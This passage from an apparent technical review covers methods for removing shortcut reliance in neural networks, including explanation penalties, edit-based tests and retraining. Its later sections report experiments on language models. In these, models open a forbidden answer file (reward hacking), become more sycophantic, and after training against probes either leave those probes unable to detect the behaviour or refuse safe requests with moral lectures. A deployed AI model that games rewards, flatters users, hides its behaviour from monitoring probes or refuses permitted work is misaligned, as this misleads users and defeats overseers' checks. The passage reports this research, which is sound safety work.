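Freezing the lower layers prevents the shortcut from moving, but it also prevents the network from learning better core features. When Fel and colleagues trained all of DINOv2 on Waterbirds, ordinary training scored 51.6% on the worst group. Penalties at the last layer, with *v* recomputed every 100 steps, raised that score to between 93% and 97.7%. Every test bird appears on both backgrounds, so these scores limit how much the classifier can still rely on the background. At 97.7%, changing the background can change the classifier's answer for at most 4.6% of birds of either type.

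The Gradient penalty achieved this while leaving the background easy to detect along its original direction. The network still encoded the background but had largely stopped relying on it, so this is removal rather than relocation. In other runs, the background could no longer be detected along its original direction. Fel and colleagues identify three ways this can happen.

*Drift* means that the shortcut moves to a new direction, which is relocation whenever later layers use that direction. Penalizing only the original direction improved worst-group accuracy, but the network began to encode the background along another direction that the penalty did not cover. The classifier depended more and more on this new direction until *v*, the penalized direction, was updated. Updating *v* every 50 steps kept this regrowth small, and worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to 95%. With updates only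 every 5,000 steps, the dependence kept returning.

*Erasure* means that the layer stops encoding the shortcut. Gradient × Input multiplies a slope by an activation, so training can lower the penalty by shrinking either one. The network often shrank the activation. Treating the activation as a constant when computing the penalty's gradient prevented this. Erasure from the last layer removes reliance, because the output depends only on what that layer contains. In practice, erasure was incomplete, and in one analysis the AUC of new linear and nonlinear probes fell from 0.98 to 0.84, still well above chance. The high worst-group accuracy is better evidence that little reliance was left.

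*Nonlinear encoding* means that the shortcut remains in a form that linear probes cannot detect. When Fel and colleagues applied LEACE at block 9, an intermediate layer, the original direction had an AUC of 0.44 for detecting the background and a new linear probe had 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. LEACE had made the average activations for land and water equal, but their covariances still differed, as in the example with *r* and *rs*, and a quadratic probe can use that difference. Projection left a similar trace.

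Two blocks later, linear probes could detect the background again, so later layers could have used it. Classifiers trained with LEACE or projection at this layer were less accurate than those trained with penalties, which is consistent with some remaining reliance on the background but doesn't prove it. The penalties did not cause nonlinear encoding here, since the original direction still detected the background with an AUC of at least 0.98.

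Fel and colleagues describe the background as having moved into the covariances. But He and colleagues found that LEACE leaves a great deal of nonlinear information even in frozen networks, so at least part of the trace was probably there from the start. The frozen-network experiment is independent evidence that the trace exists, but it cannot test for drift, which requires a network that is still training.

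### Why a deleted shortcut grows back

A two-layer linear model explains the drift. The correct output is *c* + *s*, where the core feature *c* and the shortcut *s* are independent and equal to +1 or −1. One hidden unit carries *c*, another carries *s*, and the output adds them. If we permanently delete the second unit and keep training, the output is initially *c*, so its error is −*s*. Gradient descent then adds *s* to the first unit, because the output already uses that unit. After one step of size 0.1, the unit carries *c* + 0.1*s*. By the end of training, it carries equal amounts of both, and the output is *c* + *s* again.

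In general, the weights *W*ₛ from the shortcut to the hidden units change at the rate

d*W*ₛ/d*t* = −(*Pw*) E(*δs*)

where *P* is the projection, *w* holds the output weights and *δ* is the error. The right side doesn't contain *W*ₛ, so regrowth starts immediately even if the deletion was perfect. It needs only an output that still uses the remaining directions and an error that is correlated with the shortcut. A strong penalty on a fixed direction has the same effect in this model, because it also blocks only that direction.

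The new encoding shares a direction with the core feature, so another deletion would do more damage. In the example, the average activation now differs along the first unit, and deleting that unit would also remove *c*. With more hidden units and more training, the two directions can gradually separate.

Regrowth is slower if the core features can partly replace the shortcut. Fel and colleagues solve a simplified version in which the shortcut has a correlation of 0.95 with one combination of core features. If training stops at the best moment, the model has recovered about 98% of the lost performance, measured by the loss, but only 53% of its reliance on the shortcut. If the two were uncorrelated, the same recovery in performance would bring back 86% of the reliance. In the limiting case, where the combination copies the shortcut exactly, the equations imply that half the reliance returns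 and stays, even though the core features alone would be enough.

Fel and colleagues found that frequently recomputing the projection did not prevent a small nonlinear network from returning to the shortcut. The network had one block of units below the deletion and one above it. Its best possible accuracy was 79.2% with the shortcut and 60.8% without it. With a fixed projection, a new linear probe recovered the shortcut perfectly within 100 steps. When they recomputed the projection every 20 steps, accuracy just after each new deletion stayed near 61% for the first few hundred steps. By step 800, it was within one point of the 79.2% maximum in all five runs, so the network was again using the shortcut almost fully, through a code that deleting the concept direction did not remove.

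The code was roughly the shortcut multiplied by a combination of core features, divided by the overall size of the input. This formula explained 92 to 94% of the code's variance. An untrained network already contained a weak version of the code. During training, the code grew stronger and the block above learned to decode it. When the researchers removed that block and left only a linear output, the network could not use the code. Accuracy then fell to chance, because repeated deletions removed the core features too.

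This is the clearest demonstration that a network can rely on a shortcut that linear probes barely detect, but the network had only seven inputs and two small blocks. The refresh rate needed to produce a nonlinear encoding also varied between runs. In another run, updates every 20 steps still led to a linear encoding, and only updates at least every 10 steps produced a nonlinear one. At the last layer of the Waterbirds networks, recomputing LEACE at every step did not produce a nonlinear encoding, which is what the theory predicts for a linear output.

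### Five levels of monitoring

Fel and colleagues propose five levels of monitoring, ordered by how much of the original detector may change:

1. Reuse the original linear probe.
2. Fit a new linear probe at the same layer.
3. Fit a nonlinear probe at the same layer.
4. Fit a probe at another layer.
5. Have a separate model examine the input or output.

The fifth level cannot establish what the trained network encodes. For each case, the table shows the usual results from the first three levels and whether the network still relies on the shortcut.

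| State of the shortcut | Original probe | New linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded but ignored | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it | No |
| Drift | Often weakens | Detects it | Detects it | Yes, if later layers use the new direction |
| Complete erasure from the layer | Fails | Fails | Fails | Not through this layer |
| Nonlinear encoding | Fails | Fails | Detects it | Only if later layers decode it |

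The fourth level helps when the shortcut is encoded nonlinearly, because a later layer may make the encoding linear again, as happened two blocks above the LEACE deletion. It also helps when the shortcut bypasses the monitored layer. Fel and colleagues warn that a network might also spread a concept across layers or encode it through products of several features, which could require other detectors.

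None of the five levels measures reliance. For Waterbirds, that took test images showing the same birds on both backgrounds.

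## Changing the shortcut itself, as a training method and as a test

Developers can test directly whether a network relies on a shortcut by editing only the shortcut in its inputs, for instance by swapping a photograph's background or removing its watermark. They can also train on the edited inputs instead of penalizing an explanation.

### Testing with edits

In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) tested a network that detects objects in everyday photographs. When they hid the people in pictures of people with tennis rackets, the network's prediction about the racket changed 63% of the time. For one of these pictures, a heat map gave little sign that the network relied on the person. But the network missed the racket when the person was removed, and still reported a racket when only the person was left.

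A gray box over a person is unusual, so the edit itself may have caused some of these changes. But unedited pictures support the result, since the network detected 86.6% of rackets in pictures with people and 41.2% in pictures without.

Dataset statistics could not have replaced the test. People appear in 54% of the pictures with toothbrushes, the same share as in the whole collection, but hiding the people changed the network's answer about toothbrushes at least 40% of the time. Plumb and colleagues also built training sets in which one object almost always appeared with another, and for 5 of the 13 pairs, the network lost little or no accuracy on balanced data.

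An edit can also add the shortcut. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) describes pasting a suspected pattern into images of other classes to see whether the network then assigns them to the class that usually has the pattern.

Large edits tend to change a network's score whatever they alter, so the test needs a comparison. When Alavi compared suspicious edits with minor pixel changes, the test also flagged 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing one land background with another. Comparing suspicious edits with placebos of the same kind instead brought that number to zero, but Alavi made this correction after seeing the problem.

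An edit test uses only the model's outputs, so it can detect dependence on a shortcut that the penalized explanation method doesn't show, or that has taken another internal form. If the edit is large enough, the test can also detect dependence that arises between the training points. Changing a skin patch from absent to fully visible reveals the S-shaped response that a gradient penalty misses, but wouldn't reveal a response that occurs only when patches are half-faded. The test can't detect dependence on another shortcut unless someone edits that shortcut too.

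A test that edits one shortcut can miss it if other shortcuts compensate. In one of Alavi's examples, the core feature adds 1 to the score for the correct class and two shortcuts add 0.8 each, for a total of 2.6. Reversing one shortcut lowers the score to 1.0, so the answer stays the same. Reversing both lowers it to −0.6, and the answer is wrong. Editing one shortcut at a time would therefore reveal both if the test measured the score, but neither if it only counted changed answers.

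The same thing happened in networks that classified cats and dogs with the help of eight added shortcuts. Counting how often a single edit changed the answer revealed no shortcuts in three of five runs, but measuring scores revealed all eight.

Scores from single edits can also miss a shortcut. If a network responds to whether a picture contains a watermark *or* a text tag, removing one of them from a picture with both doesn't change the output, and only a test of combinations would reveal the dependence. With *k* shortcuts that each have two values, there are 2ᵏ combinations, or 256 for eight shortcuts. Testing them all may often be unnecessary, since with four shortcuts, Alavi predicted accuracy on all 16 combinations almost perfectly from each image's response to single edits (*R*² = 0.996). Even a complete test of the listed shortcuts doesn't detect reliance on unlisted ones.

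### Training on edited inputs

The simplest way to train on edits is to add counterexamples, as CAIPI does. On Decoy MNIST, this worked as well as a gradient penalty. Friedrich and colleagues tried both methods on pictures of clothes with the same gray squares. Test accuracy was 58.3% with ordinary training, 87.7% with counterexamples and 89.4% with the gradient penalty. Penalties on Grad-CAM and contextual decomposition reached 78.6% and 76.7%. Networks trained without squares scored 89.1%, so the two best methods recovered nearly all the lost accuracy.

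Careless editing can create a new shortcut. If developers cover the people in racket pictures with gray boxes and change nothing else, gray boxes will appear only in pictures with rackets. Plumb and colleagues' method, SPIRE, therefore uses edits that balance the whole training set. Suppose 90 pictures show a racket and a person, 10 only a racket, 10 only a person and 90 neither. SPIRE adds 80 edited pictures to each of the two small groups, half made by removing an object and half by adding one. All four groups then have 90 pictures, and gray boxes are equally common with and without rackets.

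Plumb and colleagues compared SPIRE with five other methods, including the CDEP penalty and Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty, on eight pairs of objects. SPIRE was the most accurate on balanced data whenever the correlation was strong. Neither penalty helped when the shortcut indicated that the object was absent, as when a network learns that a picture with a cat contains no tie.

SPIRE improved average precision, a measure of detection quality, by varying amounts on balanced data. The score rose only from 46.2 to 47.3 on a large photo collection with many shortcuts, but from 48.9 to 83.2 on a task of telling runways from streets, where the network had relied on airplanes.

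Developers can also add a *consistency term*, which penalizes differences between the network's outputs for an input *x* and its edited copy *Tx*:

*L* = ℓ(*f*(*Tx*), *y*) + *μ* KL( *p*(· | *x*) ‖ *p*(· | *Tx*) )

Here ℓ is the task loss, *μ* is a weight, and KL measures how much the two sets of class probabilities differ. The KL term directly penalizes the network's reliance on the shortcut, at least for the edits used, whereas an explanation penalty acts on a description of the network.

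### Group labels and last-layer retraining

GroupDRO needs no edits, but developers have to label the shortcut in every training image. It chooses the parameters *θ* that minimize the highest average loss of any group *g*:

min_θ max_g E_g[ ℓ(*θ*; *x*, *y*) ]

Sagawa and colleagues found that this objective often achieves little by itself. A large network can fit every training image, so the loss approaches zero in all groups and no group gets priority. In recognizing blond celebrities, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with or without GroupDRO. When they stopped training early, it was 88.3% with GroupDRO and 25.0% without.

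Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps an ordinary trained network and refits only the last layer, on a smaller set of images in which all groups are equally common. It assumes the network already encodes the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on a version of Waterbirds in which every training background matched the bird. The network scored 38.4% on its worst group, but 94% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain gray. It had evidently learned to recognize the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

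This assumption can fail. Alavi's cat-and-dog networks, which started from random weights, reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.3% after full retraining on edited images, but only 19.0% when Alavi retrained just the last layer. For a pretrained network on bird photographs, the figures were 98.2% and 95.7%. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) note that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by refitting a classifier on features from all layers.

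### Penalties and rivals on the same data

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared these methods with RR-ClArC, the penalty on a concept direction. It used nine versions of five image collections, including faces, tissue samples and synthetic squares. In eight of the nine, the training set had 800 images, with only eight in each group where the shortcut was misleading.

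They also tested counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which generates its own edits. For each image, CFKD searches for a small, realistic change that changes the network's prediction. A human expert or another model then checks whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the network was probably responding to a shortcut, and the edited image is added to the training set with its original label.

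The table averages their results over the nine versions. "All groups" is the mean of the four groups' accuracies.

| Method | All groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| GroupDRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| Projection of the concept direction | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| Concept penalty (RR-ClArC) | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

The comparison favors CFKD because its judge was a model trained on balanced data, which the other methods never had. It also puts DFR at a disadvantage, because Delzer and Bender refit the last layer on reused training images, usually 32 of them. The network had often classified all of these correctly already, so there was little left to learn. On ovarian follicles, where 372 images were available, DFR beat the concept penalty, 82.7% to 79.8%.

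The concept penalty was also sensitive to the shortcut labels. When Delzer and Bender inferred these labels by clustering heat maps, its accuracy on the follicles fell to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. For four of the nine versions, clustering gave no usable labels. Most validation sets contained only two images from each rare group, so luck probably influenced the choice of settings for every method that used these groups.

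### PEEL and the cost of bad edits

Alavi's procedure, PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn), combines the edit test with edit-based training:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way and list candidate edits, such as replacing the background.
2. Apply each edit to held-out inputs, and let an automatic validator discard results in which the core feature seems to have changed.
3. Keep the edits that change the network's score significantly more than harmless edits do.
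4. Check a random sample of each remaining edit, and drop the edit if its error rate could exceed a set limit.
5. Retrain on edited inputs with a consistency term and weight decay.
6. Repeat from step 2 until no further edit passes step 3.

In Alavi's linear model, where partial coverage can help the worst group while harming others, this procedure removes the most salient shortcuts first.

The checks matter because a bad edit changes the core feature but keeps the label, as when an editor replaces a waterbird along with the water behind it. If the core feature is right in a share *p* of training examples and a share *δ* of the edits are bad, its accuracy falls to *p* − *δ*(2*p* − 1). The core must still outweigh the shortcuts that no edit covers. If *R* is their total salience and σ is the function that turns a score into a probability, the share of bad edits must stay below

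*δ*\* = ( *p* − σ(*R*) ) / ( 2*p* − 1 )

In the earlier car example, the car's shape is right 85% of the time, the background 90% and the other object 80%. If edits cover only the background, σ(*R*) is 0.80 and the tolerance is 0.05/0.70, or about 7%. If they cover both shortcuts, the tolerance is 50%. If they cover only the other object, the tolerance is negative, so the worst group fails even with perfect edits.

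Alavi tested this on Waterbirds-2S, the bird photographs with backgrounds and watermarks as shortcuts. When only the background was edited, making 5% of the edits bad lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. The formula had predicted that the method would tolerate 10%. A version that accounts for the scarcity of waterbirds gives 3%, but Alavi derived it after seeing the result. With 10% bad edits, worst-group accuracy was 96.9% without the consistency term and 85.9% with it, because the term pushes the network to give the same answer for two different birds.

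If the training data contain no noise, a single bad edit can be enough to make a classifier ignore the core feature. Suppose the core feature and one uncovered shortcut both match the label in every original example, and they add *u* and *v* to the score for the correct label. The margin is *u* + *v* for a genuine example and *v* − *u* for a bad edit, which reverses the core feature. Without weight decay, long training approaches the weights that maximize the smallest margin for a fixed overall weight size. The smaller of these two margins is *v* − |*u*|, which is largest when *u* = 0, so the classifier ends up using only the shortcut.

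In a simulation with 1,000 examples, one bad edit reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. Weight decay restores some tolerance of bad edits, and so does a single genuine example in which the shortcut points to the wrong label. Accuracy fell more gradually in deep networks. When edits covered all four shortcuts in the cat-and-dog images, making 30% of the edits bad lowered worst-group accuracy from 73.3% to 54.7%.

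### What the certificate covers

PEEL also produces a certificate, an upper limit on the error rate under the edits it used. If an edit preserves the label, the network can be wrong on the edited input only if it was wrong on the original or if its answer changed. With high probability, the error rate is therefore at most

error on original data + *ε*₁ + max_t ( *c*_t + *ε*₂ ) / ( 1 − *d*_t )

where *c*_t is the share of answers that accepted edits of type *t* change, and *d*_t is an upper limit on the share of bad edits, taken from the audit. The terms *ε*₁ and *ε*₂ allow for sampling error.

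Suppose a network is wrong on 3% of 1,000 original examples, one type of edit changes 4% of its answers on another 1,000, and none of 50 checked edits is bad. The certified limit on the error rate is then about 17%, with 95% confidence. Most of that 17% comes from the small samples. On the bird photographs, the certified limits were between 7.8% and 8.9%, while the measured rates were between 1.6% and 1.8%.

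The certificate doesn't cover shortcuts that no edit changes, or inputs where several edited shortcuts change at once. It bounds only the average error over edited inputs, so the error rate could be much higher in the group where the shortcut always misleads. It also assumes that the validator accepts edits regardless of the image's content. If the validator passed only images that the network already got wrong, and the edits never changed an answer, the true error rate on those images would be 100%, but the certificate could show a low one. The data and the audit must also be new, because reusing examples that helped choose the edits would invalidate the statistics.

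### Exact and generated edits

On standard benchmarks, Alavi compared edits listed by hand with edits from MD-PEEL, which proposes edits automatically. In MD-PEEL, a vision-language model describes the images that a network finds difficult and those it classifies most confidently. A language model then turns the differences between the two groups into proposed edits. These proposals are either used to select from a library of exact edits or sent to an image generator.

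The table shows worst-group accuracy. Spawrious is the set of AI-generated dog pictures. Its one-to-one version links each breed to one background, and its many-to-many version links groups of breeds to groups of backgrounds.

| Training | Waterbirds-2S | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | Blond hair | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, many-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.5% | 74.1% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 55.1% | 34.1% |
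| PEEL, exact edits | 98.2% | 94.0% | 94.1% | – | – | – |
| MD-PEEL, exact edits | 98.0% | 93.5% | 94.1% | – | – | – |
| MD-PEEL, generated edits | 78.9% | 80.0% | 72.0% | 42.8% | 73.2% | 46.5% |
| GroupDRO | 85.6% | 86.3% | 80.5% | 87.6% | 80.1% | 40.2% |
| DFR | 89.6% | 92.2% | 86.9% | 89.9% | 71.9% | 44.1% |

With exact edits, both versions beat the methods that use group labels. But these edits reuse the cut-out objects and separate backgrounds used to build the benchmarks, which ordinary photographs don't have. Reusing them amounts to having an almost unlimited supply of balanced images.

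Generated edits helped on five of the six benchmarks but mostly did worse than group labels. They rarely damaged the object, but on the benchmarks where Alavi could check, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background. They didn't help on the celebrity photographs, where the audit rejected the direct edit to gender in one run and no edit remained in the other two.

### Two explanations of the same data

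All these methods need someone to say which feature is the shortcut. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove that the training data alone can't settle this. In their example, a digit's shape matches its label in 75% of training images and its color in 85%, with independent errors. Two different processes could have produced these images:

- The shape determines the label with 75% reliability everywhere. The color matches the label in 80% of images from one source and 90% from another.
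- The color determines the label with 85% reliability everywhere. The shape matches the label in 80% of images from one source and 70% from the other.

If each source supplies half the images, the combined data are identical in both cases, but the right classifier uses shape in the first and color in the second. Their Theorem 1 extends this to other distributions, so collecting more of the same images wouldn't help. Alavi gives a short proof for two features. When shape and color disagree, any answer is right under one account and wrong under the other, so a classifier's accuracies under the two accounts add up to 100% on these images.

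Lin and colleagues trained some networks on images where shape was the stable feature and others on images where color was, then tested them on images where the unstable feature usually pointed to the wrong label. EIIL, which infers groups without labels, scored 67.2% when shape was stable and 17.8% when color was. Ordinary training scored 14.5% and 80.1%. Each of these methods has a built-in preference that suits one of the two cases. Invariant risk minimization, which looks for a single classifier that works best in every source, scored 66.4% and 84.7%, but it requires a record of which source each image came from.

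### Where an explanation penalty is still useful

A mask can also supply the missing information, and sometimes it is the only practical way to do so. GroupDRO and DFR need examples from every group they are supposed to protect, but the skin-lesion archive has no malignant images with a patch. A mask over the patches in benign images is enough for a gradient penalty. A concept penalty needs images of at least one class both with and without the shortcut, which the benign images provide.

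A penalty can also be the better choice when a shortcut is hard to edit and balanced images are scarce. In blond-hair classification with only eight training images in each rare group, Delzer and Bender's concept penalty reached worst-group accuracies of 55.8% and 66.1% under two distributions of the shortcut, compared with 39.4% and 43.0% for GroupDRO. The penalty's advantage probably depends on the shortage of data, because GroupDRO and DFR both exceeded 87% in Alavi's experiments with the full collection, where the smallest group has 1,387 training images.

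Sometimes an edit exists but is too unrealistic to train on directly. In *Explanation is All You Need in Distillation*, Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi (2024) used pictures of objects in which every training background matched the object. They trained a teacher network on copies with random noise as the background. The teacher scored 71.4% on such copies but only about 15% on unedited pictures. They then trained a second network on the unedited pictures to reproduce the teacher's LRP heat maps.

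The second network scored 73.6% with familiar backgrounds and 69.2% with misleading ones. Ordinary training scored 73.4% and 9.8%, and Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty scored 29.1% and 11.5%. Bassi and colleagues attribute the difference partly to leaving out the usual loss on the labels, which would have kept rewarding use of the background. Their method still depends on an edit or an unbiased teacher, but it doesn't need shortcut-free images for tuning, whereas the gradient penalty did poorly even with them.

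If developers can't edit the shortcut realistically, they also lack the most direct test of whether training worked. For the skin-lesion archive, the safest check would be to collect photographs of melanomas with a patch beside them.

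## Penalizing internal concepts in language models

Some wrong reasons do not correspond to a part of the input that can be masked, as the background of a photograph can. For example, a chatbot may answer a question correctly, then switch to a wrong answer when the user objects. Masking the objection would be a mistake, because a good chatbot has to take objections into account. The wrong reason here is the chatbot's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Another wrong reason is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in training in a way the task's designers did not intend, such as looking up the answer. To penalize such reasons, developers look for them in the model's activations, using a probe or a concept direction.

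Fel and colleagues distinguish relying on a concept from *expressing* it. A model expresses a concept when the concept appears in its output or activations. A chatbot can refuse to explain how to build a bomb only if its answer relies on recognizing that the request is harmful. Penalizing that reliance would make the chatbot less safe, so developers penalize harmful content in its answers instead. With sycophancy, they aim to reduce the reliance itself.

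### Changing the text or changing the score

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer gets a reward, and training makes the answers with high rewards more likely. Developers can subtract a cost based on a probe's score from the reward. For an answer *τ* to a prompt *x* with a single score *z*, Fel and colleagues write the gradient of the average cost as a sum of two terms:

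∇E[*ρ*(*z*)] = E[ *ρ*(*z*) ∇log *π*(*τ* | *x*) ] + E[ *ρ*′(*z*) ∇*z* ]

Here *π*(*τ* | *x*) is the probability that the model writes this answer, *ρ* converts the score into a penalty, *ρ*′ is the slope of *ρ*, and ∇ is the derivative with respect to the model's parameters. The full version sums the scores of all the answer's tokens (word pieces), giving later ones less weight. The log *π* term changes which answers the model writes, while the ∇*z* term changes an answer's score without changing its text.

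Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability *q*, and the penalty is *a* for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. The average penalty is *qa*, and by the product rule it changes by *a* d*q* + *q* d*a*. Training can push it toward zero by making harmful answers rare, or by changing the activations until the probe no longer detects harmful answers. If *q* = 0.5 and *a* = 0, the average penalty is zero but half of the answers are still harmful. Changing the activations may be easier, because a linear probe checks only one direction among thousands, and a shift along that direction can leave the text unchanged.

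Developers can avoid this problem by treating the score as a fixed number, so that only the log *π* term remains. The activations may still shift as a side effect of training. To keep such shifts from affecting the score, developers can run the answers through a frozen copy of the original model and compute the score from its activations. A given text then always gets the same score, so training can lower the penalty only by changing the text. The new text may be better, or the frozen copy may score it incorrectly.

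### Sycophancy that no single example shows

Blank and colleagues (2026) observed that OLMo 3, an open family of language models, becomes more sycophantic during *direct preference optimization* (DPO). This stage trains the model on pairs of replies and makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. To measure sycophancy, they asked the model factual multiple-choice questions, objected to its answers and recorded how often it changed them.

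The cause is hard to find in the data. When Fel and colleagues had a language model judge the training replies, it labeled fewer than 1% as sycophantic, and more of these were rejected replies than preferred ones. Removing 30,000 pairs that a sycophancy probe flagged reduced the effect only slightly. The likely cause is that Qwen3-32B, which wrote the preferred replies, is more than ten times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. Training on the contrast between their replies may pass on the larger model's sycophancy along with its abilities.

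Fel and colleagues therefore acted on the training signal as a whole. DPO widens a margin, which measures how strongly the model favors the preferred reply over the rejected one. They computed a sycophancy direction from the difference in average activations between replies that give in to the user and replies that don't, and penalized the margin's dependence on this direction using the squared Gradient × Input score. In a 7-billion-parameter model, sycophancy stayed close to its level before DPO, and average accuracy on six benchmarks was about the same as after ordinary DPO. The penalty also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

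Bergen and colleagues (2026) show that such methods can keep a model from learning an unwanted concept by acting on the data, the inputs, the reward or the representation. In the sycophancy experiments, only methods that acted on the representation did well. Filtering the data and penalizing individual replies through the reward worked no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy but gives up a similar share of the gains from DPO. *Inoculation prompting*, which asks for the unwanted behavior in the training prompts so that the model has less reason to adopt it elsewhere, also worked no better. Adding the sycophancy direction to the activations during training gave moderate results. Penalties based on shuffling or noise failed, although all seven attribution penalties had worked about equally well on a frozen image network.

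Casademunt and colleagues (2025) delete unwanted concepts from the model's internal representation during fine-tuning. Deletion applies to every training example, whereas developers can restrict a penalty to certain contexts. As with the image networks, the model may rebuild the concept along another direction as training continues.

After training with the sycophancy penalty, the original direction detected sycophancy slightly less well, with its AUC falling from 0.981 to 0.931. A new linear probe still perfectly separated replies that gave in from replies that held firm. The model therefore still encodes the difference when it processes such replies, but it gives in less often in its own. The detection figures come from a single training run, and the behavioral test covers only one form of sycophancy.

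Fel and colleagues also located the change within the model by copying five consecutive layers, ending at or just above the penalized one, from the penalized model into the ordinary DPO model. This recovered up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy and changed average benchmark accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

### A file the model must not open

To study reward hacking, Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gives only a range that contains the target and forbids opening a separate file that contains the exact number. A correct solution after *n* attempts earns 0.8 + 0.2/*n*, so a model that knows the target at the start earns more. Ordinary training raised the share of runs in which the model opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates.

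They then subtracted a score for forbidden actions from the reward. Each run's score was its highest activation along a concept direction or a probe's direction, compared with the other runs in its group of 32. They took the score from the current model, with or without gradients, or from a separate frozen model. Every version nearly eliminated the forbidden behavior within about ten updates, and the model went on to solve 96 to 98% of the problems without opening the file. Discarding the runs that opened the file worked in only one of three attempts.

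The trained models behaved equally well, but the original probe did not work equally well on all of them. To test it, Fel and colleagues passed recorded runs of the untrained model through each trained model. The probe's balanced accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when gradients had passed through the score during training. It was 87 to 90% for the other versions. A new linear probe reached 97 to 98% on every trained model. Passing gradients through the score had therefore changed both the behavior and the way the model encoded it, so the original probe could no longer have reliably warned developers if the behavior had returned.

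In this environment, the target is always the lowest number in the stated range, and a model can learn that pattern instead of opening the file. Despite the high rate of honest solutions, the penalty may therefore have replaced a forbidden shortcut with one that nobody had marked.

A test on chess puzzles is more convincing because no such pattern helps there. The models had not been trained on these puzzles, and a forbidden file contained the best move. The untrained model opened the file in 30% of puzzles and solved 26% honestly. After ordinary training on Countdown, the model opened the file in 99% and solved 1% honestly. The penalized models opened it in at most 0.4%. They solved 48 to 60% honestly when the score came from the current model, and 71% when it came from the frozen one.

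### Harmful and toxic answers

Libon, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, used probes as the only signal for making models safer. They started with Mistral 7B, which has little training to refuse harmful requests, and a version of Llama 3 8B whose developers had removed its refusal behavior. Each model writes answers, and a probe for harmfulness gives each token a score *z*. The loss is max(0, 1 + *z*), which is zero when *z* is at or below −1, and gradients pass through the score into the model. A KL term keeps the model's outputs on ordinary requests close to the original ones.

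With a fixed probe, the loss fell to zero while average harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is relocation, because the activations crossed the probe's boundary but the model kept giving harmful answers. When Libon and colleagues updated the probe after every training step, harmfulness fell substantially. The same method made Qwen3-14B more honest on a test of whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure. Its score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with several linear probes at each layer.

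The safer models rarely refused. One responded to a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for a "bomb" chicken dish, and Mistral often produced broken text. The loss penalizes activations that the probe classifies as harmful, but doesn't specify what a good answer is.

New linear probes detected harmfulness with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, close to the original models' 0.88 and 0.89, and dishonesty with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. Libon and colleagues do not report how well the original probes still worked. Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiment and did test this. They also tried another method, which takes a harmfulness score from a frozen copy of the model and uses it only as a reward. The table gives their results for Mistral on prompts they did not use to choose settings. In the "compliant opening" column, the test forces the answer to begin as if the model had agreed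 to help.

| Training | Harmfulness | Harmfulness, compliant opening | Safe prompts answered | Original probe (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.77 | 91% | 0.87 |
| DPO with a text-based judge | 0.38 | 0.62 | 91% | 0.86 |
| Updated probe, gradients through the score | 0.21 | 0.22 | 91% | 0.64 |
| Score from a frozen copy, used as a reward | 0.01 | 0.02 | 67% | 0.84 |

Training with the reward removed nearly all harmful answers and left the original probe almost intact, but the model also refused many safe requests. On Llama, the original probe's AUC was 0.52 after training with gradients and 0.85 after training with the reward. The comparison is not quite even because Fel and colleagues tried more combinations of settings for the reward, and they ran each setting only once.

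Two other results make it more likely that the direct gradients caused the damage to the probe. When they used the updated probe's score as a reward instead, the original probe kept an AUC of 0.84 to 0.86. They also took a loss based on the frozen copy and added a penalty that sent gradients through the trained model's own activations. With this addition alone, the original probe's AUC on Mistral was 0.67 instead of 0.82, and on Llama it was 0.74 instead of 0.84.

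Rotation of the concept direction did not explain the difference. On Mistral, the harmfulness direction rotated by up to 62 degrees when gradients passed through the probe. It also rotated by about 50 degrees with the frozen copy, but there the original probe kept working. A probe can still work after such a rotation if harmful and harmless texts stay on the correct sides of its boundary.

Both methods failed in longer runs. After 400 updates with gradients through the score, the original probe's AUC on Mistral was 0.30, so it tended to rank harmful answers below harmless ones. New linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87. With the reward from the frozen copy, the original probe's AUC stayed at about 0.85 and measured harmfulness stayed at 0.01, but the answers to harmful prompts became long moral lectures or chains of refusals. Mistral then answered only 40% of safe prompts, and Llama 58%.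 The model could not change how the frozen copy scored a text, so it learned to write useless text that scored low.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025), an earlier study of a smaller model, also compared the two ways of using a probe. Gemma-3-1B wrote five replies to each toxic online comment, and either a text classifier or a probe chose the least toxic reply as preferred and the most toxic as rejected. DPO then trained the model on these pairs, so no gradients passed through the probe. Before training, 23% of replies were toxic.

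| Source of the preferences | Toxic replies | Held-out probes (AUC) | New probes (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
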